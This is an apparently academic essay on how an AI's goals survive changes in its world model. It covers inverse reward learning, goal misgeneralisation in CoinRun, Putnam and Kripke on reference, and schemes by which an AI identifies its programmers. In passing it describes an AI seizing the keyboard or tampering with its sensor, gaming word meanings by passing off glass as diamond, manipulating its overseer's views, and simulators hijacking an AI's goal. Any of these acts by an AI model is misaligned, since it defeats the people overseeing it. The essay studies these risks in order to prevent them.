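Suppose a controller learns by watching a householder work a heater by hand. Pressing the switch up makes the room warm at the next step, and pressing it down makes the room cold. The householder's true reward is 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold, so they press up. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one.

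| Room now | Switch | Room next | True reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Up | Warm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm | Down | Cold | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cold | Up | Warm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold | Down | Cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward is 0.5 for pressing up and 0 for pressing down, whatever the temperature. It explains the householder's behaviour perfectly. But if an electrician rewires the switch so that "up" turns the heater off, the controller will keep pressing up and the room will stay cold. The shaping was harmless under the old wiring but now does damage, because the controller stored its reward by state and action, and those values depended on how the switch was wired.

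More observation of the same house would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert who usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Even if the learner knows the expert's policy π exactly, it can choose any function v over the states and find a reward that fits:

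f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state, and λ measures how random the expert's choices are. The learner cannot see v, the total future reward that the expert expects from each state. If v is the same for both rooms, the formula gives the reward for pressing up, apart from a constant. If v is 1 higher for the warm room, the formula gives the householder's true reward. The householder would make the same mistakes equally often under either reward.

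### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. A controller restricted in this way cannot reward pressing the switch. To explain why the householder presses up, it has to give the warm room a higher reward than the cold one, so after the rewiring it will press down to warm the room.

They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a certain condition, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. The learned reward therefore works under any dynamics. The condition is, roughly, that chains of shared predecessors connect all the states, where two states share a predecessor if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues found that this condition leaves the role of the actions unclear.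 A world with only one action can meet it, yet watching someone who has no choices reveals nothing about what they want. Their corrected condition also requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects.

Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent that used the learned state-only reward worked out how to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for an agent that reused a policy copied from the healthy ant and 315.5 for one trained on the true reward, so the learned reward transferred, but with a large loss.

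The restriction also rules out some things people want. A householder who dislikes paying for electricity wants a warm house but also wants to run the heater less. A state-only reward can include this second preference only if the state records the cost, so the designer has to know about the preference in advance.

### Learning from several environments

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the same person under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way, as the two wirings of the heater do. A householder who presses up before the rewiring and down afterwards is clearly not trying to get a particular switch position. Two experts with the same reward but different values of γ can also be enough.

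These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, of how learning from a finite number of demonstrations can fail. An expert prefers one of two states, but in both training environments its actions have almost no effect on which state comes next, so it acts almost at random. A reward with the opposite sign then fits the behaviour nearly as well as the true one, even though the two environments pass the test for exact identification. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave the state the expert preferred.

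Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle θ. In each environment, some changes to the reward can't be detected from the expert's behavior, and θ measures how much these undetectable changes differ between the two environments. If the learned reward explains both experts to within a small error ε, its error in any new environment is at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times larger. With one expert, they can guarantee approximate transfer only to similar dynamics. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, so the guarantees may require very accurate learning.

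Even when the dynamics are similar, whether a learned reward transfers depends on what form the reward can take. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. Under the old wiring, pressing up never led to a cold room, so the controller has no evidence about the reward for "press up, room becomes cold". It could assign a million points to that event and still fit all its data. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any expected value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even a slight change in dynamics can leave two equally well-supported rewards as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows.

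It proves a similar result for agents that discount the future differently. Suppose the controller learns a shaped reward from a householder whose γ is 0.5, but plans with a γ of 0.6. The shaping no longer cancels and leaves an extra (0.5 − 0.6)Φ(s′) at each step. If Φ is 100 for a warm room, the controller in effect loses 10 points whenever the room becomes warm, which far outweighs the true reward of 1.

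If one environment reveals too little about the reward, a learner might choose which others to see demonstrations in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner first watches the expert in each available environment, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

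Villin and colleagues prove that the error in a new environment has two parts: one that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and one that no number of demonstrations will reduce, because it comes from features of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Their experiments use small worlds with finitely many states and rewards that are linear in known features. They also describe work by Hao and colleagues (2026) that guarantees transfer from one environment to a particular target if the demonstrations cover the situations that matter in the target.

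### When the states themselves change

All of these theorems assume that the old and new environments have the same states and actions. An electrician can change what the switch does, but the possible states are still a warm room and a cold one. In an ontological crisis, the list of states changes too.

The standard mathematics for relating two lists of states comes from attempts to make large problems smaller. Bisimulation, which de Blanc used to compare two models, can also group the states of a single Markov decision process. It puts two states in the same group if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. An agent can then plan with groups instead of states and lose nothing. An *MDP homomorphism* (MDP stands for Markov decision process) is more flexible because it can also match different actions. It consists of a map f from detailed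 states to coarse ones and, for each state s, a map gₛ from detailed actions to coarse ones, such that

R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), gₛ(a))

P(next state falls in group t | s, a) = P̄(t | f(s), gₛ(a))

where R and P are the detailed model's rewards and probabilities, and R̄ and P̄ are the coarse model's. The rewired heater is a simple case. If f leaves the rooms alone and g exchanges "up" and "down", both equations hold for the householder's true reward. A plan for the old heater then becomes a plan for the new one.

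But both methods, like Tao and colleagues' distance between states, need the reward as an input. Suppose the controller gets a humidity sensor and can distinguish four states: warm and dry, warm and humid, cold and dry, cold and humid. If humidity has no effect on the heater and the householder doesn't care about it, a bisimulation merges the four states back into two. If the householder hates humid warmth, the two warm states have different rewards and must stay separate. The controller cannot determine which case applies without a reward for all four states, and the old reward covers only two. It could copy the old reward for "warm" to both warm states, and the merger would then succeed, but only by assuming that humidity doesn't matter.

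A homomorphism also preserves a mistaken reward as faithfully as a correct one. With the learned reward for pressing up, the equations hold exactly between the rewired heater and the old one if f swaps the warm and cold rooms, so that a cold room counts as a warm one, and g leaves the switch unchanged. These tools can only preserve a value that someone has already defined.

### Going right or getting the coin

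A similar ambiguity can arise when trainers give an agent the correct reward directly instead of leaving it to infer someone else's, because several goals may earn the maximum reward in training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order while an expert did the same, and the agent learned to follow the expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide, although it could observe that its reward was negative.

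The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents trained with the coin always at the right end learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 to test ACE, their algorithm for concept extrapolation. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

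ACE also explored 50 levels of the new kind, without receiving any reward, and compared what it saw with its training data. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis, which gave the agent a single bit of information.

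| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving or jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The simple rule shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the rule, and this small gain probably came from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped over the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

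With 50,000 test levels, the differences are much too large to come from the choice of levels. It is less clear how much of the gain came from finding the right goal, because after the person chose a hypothesis, the ACE agent practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward. The standard agent had no such practice. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places, so it is hard to say whether 71.70% is close to the best possible score. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result difficult for others to check, and the test covers one game with two hypotheses, one of which was correct.

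Later work has tried to prevent the wrong goal from forming during training. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only one training level in 10,000, an agent that always goes right loses almost nothing on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its largest expected *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, instead of maximising its average score. The rare level then matters much more, because the agent does badly on it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly generated levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the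 largest regret. Designers using this approach must be able to generate the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly in them, whereas ACE received no reward in the new levels.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set themselves targets and use a separate estimator to reject the ones they cannot reach. This could stop an agent from pursuing unreachable targets in an unfamiliar environment, but it would not determine whether an agent in CoinRun pursues the coin or the right-hand wall, since the agent can usually reach both.

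## What a goal refers to, and how to point an AI at the right people

De Blanc carried a goal into a new model by comparing that model with the old one. Some philosophers of language think a word can keep referring to the same thing when theories change, without any such comparison, because its reference depends on the world and the word's history as well as on its users' beliefs. If this view, called *semantic externalism*, also holds for goals, a programmer who aimed an AI at diamond was aiming it at a crystal of carbon all along, even if nobody had heard of carbon.

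### Water before chemistry

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, an English speaker on Earth, Oscar₁, had a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argues that Oscar₁'s word "water" still referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

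Someone who teaches the word by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Finding out what makes two samples the same liquid may take a great deal of science. If a visitor from Earth in 1750 had called XYZ "water", the visitor would have been wrong about which liquids were the same. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, gives the rule in roughly this form:

In any possible world, something is water exactly when it is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

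Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) offers a similar picture of names. As Michaelson (2022) explains in *The Vagaries of Reference*, somebody first names a thing, which philosophers call a baptism, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A later speaker refers to whatever was named at the start of the chain, even if the spelling has changed. But each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. In Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain.

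### A goal defined by samples

The programmers of a diamond maximizer could apply this idea by showing it a box of diamonds and defining its goal as making more of the same kind of stuff. The definition doesn't mention atoms, so it still applies when the agent discovers nuclei, and the agent learns more about what it has to make.

Putnam gives an example of an old concept being corrected in this way. Archimedes would have classified a certain metal, X, as gold because it passed every test he had. Putnam imagines modern scientists running further tests while Archimedes watches. X might separate into two metals when melted, or turn to vapour at the wrong temperature for gold. Archimedes could see that X behaved differently from his other gold and conclude that it might not be gold, before learning the theory that explained why.

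The definition also allows for mistakes in the samples. Putnam considers someone who points at a glass of gin and says "this is water". The definition assumes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water. If that assumption is false, the definition no longer applies and a fallback is used instead. A diamond maximizer could likewise ignore one piece of glass in the box, but stop and ask its programmers if most of the stones were glass. If the samples turn out to share no hidden structure, Putnam uses their superficial features to determine what the word refers to. Some diseases, for example, are defined only by shared symptoms, unlike tuberculosis, whose cases have a common cause.

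### Which kind, and who decides

A stone in the box is a diamond, but it is also a crystal, a mineral and something a jeweller would buy, so it is unclear which of these the stone is a sample of. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as".

The programmers could add a description, such as "this mineral", but its words need referents too, and if the description is false, the goal may refer to nothing. Putnam thinks that if cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, we should say that cats are robots. An agent told to protect "this species of animal" would then conclude that there were no cats to protect.

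Another answer is to choose the property that explains most of what people noticed about the sample. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and general shape, whereas being a mammal explains much less. The arrangement of carbon atoms explains why the stone is hard and clear, so this rule favours diamond over "mineral". The rule would be less useful for friendship or chairs.

Neither answer settles whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. In Putnam's account, two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" may mean the pure chemical in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. Isotopes matter to a nuclear engineer but hardly at all to a jeweller, so the question can't be settled from the samples without knowing what the programmers wanted them for.

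Kripke's account may seem to depend less on human interests, because it relies on essences, which are natures that a kind of thing has in every possible world. *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same as Kripke's* argues that the two theories are very different, although philosophers often refer to a single Kripke–Putnam theory. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's version needs essences to support his verdict about Twin Earth, and that essences do not fit the way scientists classify things. If both claims are right, nature alone does not determine which things are of the same kind.

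In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki appeal to relevant future theorists to solve the qua problem. That may suit human science, but a capable AI would probably be one of those theorists and would then help decide what its own goal had meant.

Jade is a real case in which the samples did not settle what the word refers to. The word covers two minerals with the same texture. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite contains sodium and aluminium. Putnam treats them as two kinds of jade, and says there would have been two kinds of water if H₂O and XYZ had both been common on Earth. Jadeite reached China in quantity only in the late eighteenth century. People there could feel that it was a different stone, although Putnam writes that the Chinese do not recognise a difference. They called jadeite "new jade" and came to value it as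 much as the old.

Suppose someone in 1700 had built an agent to collect jade and trained it on nephrite. The reasoning of Twin Earth implies that the agent should have rejected jadeite as a lookalike. But the people who used the word "jade" accepted jadeite. It is hard to call that a mistake, and rejecting it would not have been a mistake either. The agent could have learned the right answer only by asking them after they had decided.

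### When reference drifts

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that a name's reference can also change without anyone choosing to change it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. In Michaelson's simplified version, Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but came to believe that the place was an island. Mapmakers followed him, and the name now refers to the large island off the coast. Every speaker intended to preserve the reference, so on a simple causal theory the name should still refer to the mainland. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century.

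Michaelson defends the causal theory by allowing that people can baptise things by accident. Whether an utterance was a baptism can depend on what happens afterwards, just as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" became the first scat singing because other musicians took up the style.

If what a word refers to can depend on its future use, an AI told to make "whatever people call diamond" could cheat by selling cheap glass as diamond until the word's meaning changed. Arbital therefore calls for a proof that an agent will treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact and not as something its actions can affect. Programmers could try to ensure this by tying the goal to what "diamond" referred to when they switched the agent on. The jade collector shows the drawback, since an agent tied to the usage of 1700 might never accept jadeite.

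### Interpretations that make everything true

Putnam later argued that it is hard to see what ties words to things. In the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal", "the diamond" could refer to the Moon and "the pedestal" to the Nile, with "is on" reinterpreted to hold between the Moon and the Nile exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. The sentence would then be true in the same circumstances as before. The same reinterpretation works for a whole theory if the referents of all its words are changed together. The coin in the sealed box was a small example, because swapping heads and tails preserved every prediction.

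*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) traces the trouble to the idea that words refer to whatever makes people's theories come true. This works for a few words at a time. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and the other words in the description already have referents. But if every word got its referent this way at once, then in almost any world some assignment of referents would make the theory true. A theory that passed every test could then never be false, which Lewis finds incredible.

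One could reply that a word must have the right causal connection to its referent. Putnam answers that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "causal connection" can be reinterpreted like any other term. Lewis disagrees because he thinks an interpretation has to respect the causal connections themselves, and making a sentence about them true is not enough. Similarly, adding "goals refer to what caused them" to an AI's store of beliefs would not make its goals refer to their causes, but a program that traced those causes might.

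Lewis favoured a different constraint. Some classes of things follow real divisions in nature, which makes them more eligible to be what a word refers to. Silver things are a better candidate than metal things, green things are worse than either, and "grue" things (green if someone examines them before a certain date, and otherwise blue) are worse still. The correct interpretation balances choosing eligible referents against making the theory true. This rules out the shuffle above, because the new meaning of "is on" is highly contrived.

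Armstrong's preference for natural refactorings has a similar purpose. But for Lewis, the world determines which referents are eligible, whereas a programmer would have to write down a measure of eligibility. An obvious choice is to favor referents with short descriptions in the AI's own language, though which descriptions are short depends on the language. Eligibility also doesn't break the tie over the coin, since heads and tails are equally natural, but the word's history could. If the programmer looked at the coin before closing the box, "heads" refers to the side that was up, provided the agent can trace the word back to that moment.

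### Whether an AI's words refer

Philosophers asking what AI concepts refer to have mostly focused on the words that language models produce. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training, even if it has no beliefs or intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from more traditional externalism. In their example, Luke reads one sentence that falsely credits the mathematician Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved that result, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, but his text is still about Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not refer to anyone. A language model's training text has a history that leads back to Peano,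 as Luke's sentence does, so the model's lack of experience with Peano doesn't prevent its words from referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name, and they leave it open.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that reference requires intentions. For example, a speaker's intention determines whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think that language models have no such intentions. They also argue, against Cappelen and Dever, that a model has a single vector for the name "Muhammad", so if a famous boxer is the vector's dominant source, the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. But models adjust the vector for each word according to the surrounding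 text, so they can represent the boxer and the customer differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what would make either representation an intention.

There are positions in between. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that even very simple statistical models of word sequences produce meaningful text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that explaining reference by a causal chain alone makes it seem too insubstantial. It discusses a stricter account by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, which requires a system's internal states to carry information about the world and to have a history of selection that makes carrying it their function. This account is more relevant to goals because it covers the states that guide a system's behaviour as well as the words it produces.

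### From reference to pursuit

If an AI's concept of diamond refers to diamond, it may seem to follow that the AI pursues diamond. Putnam observes that most people want their gold wedding ring to be gold and not just look like it, although few could tell the difference. If a jeweller told them the ring was brass, they would feel cheated. They want the metal itself, and better chemistry only helps them get it.

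But the two Oscars differ only in which liquid they refer to, so either would drink whichever liquid was in front of him. Likewise, two AIs with the same program and the same inputs will do the same things, even if the samples were diamonds for one and perfect imitations for the other. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching coins, yet they went to the right. On this view, anyone who wants to know what an AI will pursue has to examine its program, and what its concepts refer to makes no further difference.

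The second answer is correct about behaviour. The first describes an agent that treats colour and weight as evidence of gold and changes its mind when an expert corrects it. An AI with that disposition would pursue what its goal really refers to, as far as it could identify it, which is what Yudkowsky's external reference semantics was meant to achieve. Externalism gives designers a standard for success, but they still have to build or train the disposition.

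The referent may also be the wrong thing to pursue. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth would be happy to drink XYZ. Even Putnam accepts that people might sometimes call XYZ water if they were using it as water.

### Finding the programmers

An AI that was unsure which isotope or mineral its programmers meant could ask them, but it would first have to identify them. Arbital points out that the AI's concept of a programmer is part of the same changing model. If the AI defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, it may not recognize them once its model contains only quantum fields.

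The AI could define its programmers as whoever types at a certain keyboard. But it could then take over the keyboard, just as the heating controller could tamper with the thermometer if it were rewarded for the reading. If the definition is loose enough to still apply when the keyboard is replaced, the AI again has to recognise the people using it.

The Arbital commenter who wanted an AI to relearn what its words refer to when its model of physics changes thought it could find its programmers the same way. The AI's beliefs about programmers might even help it judge the new theory. This seems right for ordinary discoveries, since people did not lose track of one another when they learned about atoms, but it helps less when there is real doubt about who counts as a programmer.

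One proposal on Arbital is for the AI to find its own code in its model of the world, trace the causes backwards, and pick out the agents among them. But those agents include the people who wrote the compiler, the people who paid for the project, and the programmers' parents. The qua problem arises here as it did with stones, because the causal link alone doesn't determine which of these people the goal refers to.

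Kosoy proposed a more precise test in 2022. In her scheme, an agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have acted in a way that would have prevented the AI from running. To recognise agents and their goals, the AI asks how well a program's behaviour serves each possible utility function U, and gives U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Suppose that describing U takes 100 bits and that only one random policy in 2¹⁵⁰ would serve U as well as the program does. The weight is then 2⁵⁰, so the program is probably pursuing U. A 20-bit function that half of all policies serve equally well gets a weight of only 2⁻¹⁹. The AI then classifies the precursors to find its intended users, infers their utility functions, and helps them. The test does not depend on what people are made of.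 But it also detects a burglar who could have smashed the computer, so identifying the intended users depends heavily on the classification.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, also from 2022, avoids having to define a person. The programmers generate a large random file, which is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance. Someone receives this file as a "question" and, after an interval of perhaps a day, saves another file as the "answer". The AI's goal is a mathematical formula that refers to these files. For each hypothesis about the universe, the formula finds the question file, replaces it with a different question, works out how the interval would have gone, and reads the new answer.

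The new question might be how the AI should score its actions. Nobody could answer that in a day, so the person may reply with notes and a request for another interval, in which a counterfactual version of that person continues the work. After enough intervals, the answer is a scoring rule, and the AI chooses the actions it expects to score best. None of these extra intervals takes place, and the AI only has to estimate what the result would be.

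The file identifies a particular person at a particular time without using the word "programmer". But the AI has to find the file inside a hypothesis whose format nobody knows, and a contrived enough decoder could find it in almost anything. The formula must therefore give more weight to simple decoders, much as Lewis favoured eligible referents.

### Distant simulators

Arbital credits Paul Christiano with an objection to any goal that refers to the most probable cause of the AI's data. An advanced AI could reason about superintelligent civilisations far away, and might predict that one of them would simulate many AIs with the exact data it has received. It could not then tell from the data whether it was the original or a simulation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of 999 simulations, it will be 99.9% sure that the simulators produced its data. "The cause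 of my code" would then refer to them, and they could make the AI's goal whatever they liked. They wouldn't need to send the AI any signal, because the AI only has to predict their decision.

Christiano described a related problem in 2016 for agents that, like AIXI, favour hypotheses with short descriptions. A hypothesis about our universe must also specify where in it the AI's data comes from, which may take many bits. Simulators in a simpler universe could put their copy of the data somewhere easy to specify. If that made the hypothesis that the data comes from their universe 20 bits shorter than the one about ours, it would start with about a million times the probability.

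Designers could penalise hypotheses that take a lot of computation, since a civilisation that runs simulations is hard to compute. But a full quantum description of our own universe is also hard to compute, so the penalty might push the AI towards a false model that is easier to compute. Kosoy instead changes the form of the hypotheses. In her framework, they describe the universe from the outside and do not have to specify where the AI's data comes from, which removes the simulators' main advantage. Her scheme must still reject the simulators as users in any hypothesis where they are precursors.

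Removing the simulators' motive may also help. The simulators gain nothing unless the original AI changes its behaviour, so they have no reason to simulate an AI that predictably ignores them. The designers would have to build in this refusal before the AI began to reason about simulators. Arbital also recommends that an AI with several candidate causes ask its programmers rather than act on a weighted mixture of them. Asking would not reveal which hypothesis was true, because the simulators can imitate the programmers' replies for as long as it suits them. It would be safer for the AI to act only when the human programmers in its ordinary hypothesis would approve, but its designers would need some way to mark that hypothesis as the ordinary one.

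This attack threatens only an AI that can model distant superintelligences in detail and whose goal depends on a calculation about causes.

### Which person, and when

Suppose Alice wrote an AI's code in 2030, and by 2035 she has had a stroke, changed her politics, and talked to the AI every day for five years. On a causal theory of reference, "Alice" still refers to her, but the theory doesn't determine whether the AI should follow the Alice of 2030 or the Alice of 2035 when they disagree.

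Leake's scheme would use the earlier Alice. Nothing the AI does later can change what she was like during the interval, so it gains nothing by manipulating her. But she cannot answer new questions, so the AI has to predict what she would have written. The present Alice can answer for herself and has learned things since 2030, although the AI may have caused some of her new opinions. The AI could accept only the changes that the earlier Alice would have endorsed if she had known how they would come about. That would probably exclude the effects of the stroke and include much of what she learned from reading. It might not settle which effects of the five years of conversation to accept, since she could have welcomed some of the AI's arguments and resented others.

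If Alice worked with others, and forty engineers and a manager could each have cancelled the project, they are all precursors under Kosoy's test, and they may want different things. The AI could instead answer to a role, such as the company's head of safety. A role continues when its holder resigns or dies, but anyone who obtained it by fraud would also obtain the AI's cooperation. The designers would therefore have to explain to the AI what makes a successor legitimate, and "legitimate" is harder to define with samples than "diamond".

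## Human concepts and values under scientific change

People have changed their models of the world many times without a utility function or a translation map, and most kept caring about much the same things. Philosophers disagree about how people's concepts survived these changes. Under causal theories of reference, survival seems easy because a word can keep its referent while beliefs about it change, but the history of science suggests it is harder than that.

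### One word, two masses

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution never make complete contact with each other's views. He called their theories *incommensurable*, a word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not, and in Copernicus's it was the other way round.

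Kuhn repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can be compared. For example, an astronomer can list the objects in the sky and explain how each theory sorts them. But a goal stated in the old vocabulary might have no counterpart in the new one. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest form of the problem for an artificial agent because neither logic nor more data connects the old concept to the new one.

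Kuhn's best-known example is mass. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he argues that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass are different things because Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. He adds that they remain different even at low speeds, where scientists can measure them in the same way.

Relativity in fact offers two quantities that Newton might have meant. A body's *proper mass* m₀ is its mass when measured at rest. Its *relativistic mass* grows with its speed v, where c is the speed of light:

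m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the proper mass. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them. His statements about mass fit the two quantities differently:

| Statement | Read as relativistic mass | Read as proper mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False |
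| A body's mass is the same for every observer | False | True |
| The cannonball on this table has more mass than the marble beside it | True | True |

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing about Newton's use of "mass" makes one reading correct. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, the word "partially refers" to both quantities. A statement is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both, so the remark about the cannonball is true. Neither of Newton's other two statements is true or false on its own, but anyone who asserts both says something false, because each reading makes one of them false.

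A value that depends on a scientific concept can partly survive a change in theory. For example, a freight company that charges by mass can keep its prices for every cargo it has ever carried, because rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at ordinary speeds. If it began shipping at 60% of the speed of light, a cargo's relativistic mass would be 25% greater than its rest mass. The company would then have to decide which one to charge for, since neither Newtonian mechanics nor its old price list distinguishes between them.

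Physicists eventually made a similar decision about mass. Okun (1989) writes in *The Concept of Mass* that the modern language of relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. In *On the concept of mass in relativity*, Brown (2007) attributes the decline of relativistic mass to arguments in journals and to the habits of particle physicists. The arguments were about which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners. No experiment could have settled them, since both sides agreed about how bodies move.

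### What Priestley was breathing

Unlike "mass", which had two good candidates for its referent, "phlogiston" refers to nothing. It was the name eighteenth-century chemists gave to a substance they thought burning things released. The chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and collected a gas. He believed that the mercury had absorbed phlogiston from the air, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen, although its name would seem to refer to nothing in particular, since phlogiston does not exist. Priestley reported that mice lived well in it, and that after breathing it himself his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards".

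*Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (Kitcher, 1978) concluded that different uses of the same term referred to different things. Kitcher's analogy is a millionairess who hires an impersonator to live her public life. When a neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, the name refers to the millionairess. When another neighbour mentions that Eustacia has invited them skiing, it refers to the impersonator.

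Kitcher interprets each use of a term by looking for the event that best explains why the speaker used it. Priestley's report about the mice came from watching them in a vessel of oxygen, so "dephlogisticated air" there referred to oxygen. When he reasoned that heating the calx must leave dephlogisticated air behind, he relied on an older definition of phlogiston as whatever burning things emit, and there the term referred to nothing. A community can therefore change a concept completely without a sudden break, by first adding new ways of fixing what the word refers to and later dropping the old ones.

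Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, traces the variation in what a term refers to back to scientists' intentions. They want to talk about what their colleagues are talking about, to pick out natural kinds, and to refer to things they can specify. These aims usually agree, but when they conflict, a scientist may follow different ones at different times. Kitcher accepts that theories are incommensurable in the mild sense that their terms have different sets of links to the world, but he denies that this stops later scientists from working out what earlier ones referred to.

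Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, quotes Putnam's fear of an argument by analogy: if no scientific term from more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then probably none of today's terms do either. A person who accepted this conclusion would have little confidence in any value they now state in scientific terms.

Kitcher's method blocks the argument, but it depends on distinguishing one use of a term from another, which can be difficult. Priestley did not know that his gas did not fit his definition, and he could rely on both in a single sentence. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) agrees that some of phlogiston theory's central terms can count as referring, but denies that reference is key to defending realism about science. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, instead find continuity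 in structure, both between phlogiston and oxygen chemistry and between the old fluid theory of heat and the modern theory.

The distinction does help with goals. Suppose a physician in 1780 wanted to give dephlogisticated air to patients struggling to breathe. Under the new chemistry, the physician would give them oxygen, and it would be pedantic to object that the original goal had been meaningless. The goal survives because it came from what the gas did for people. But a colleague who wanted to draw phlogiston out of patients' blood would have no corresponding goal to pursue, because that goal came from the theory alone.

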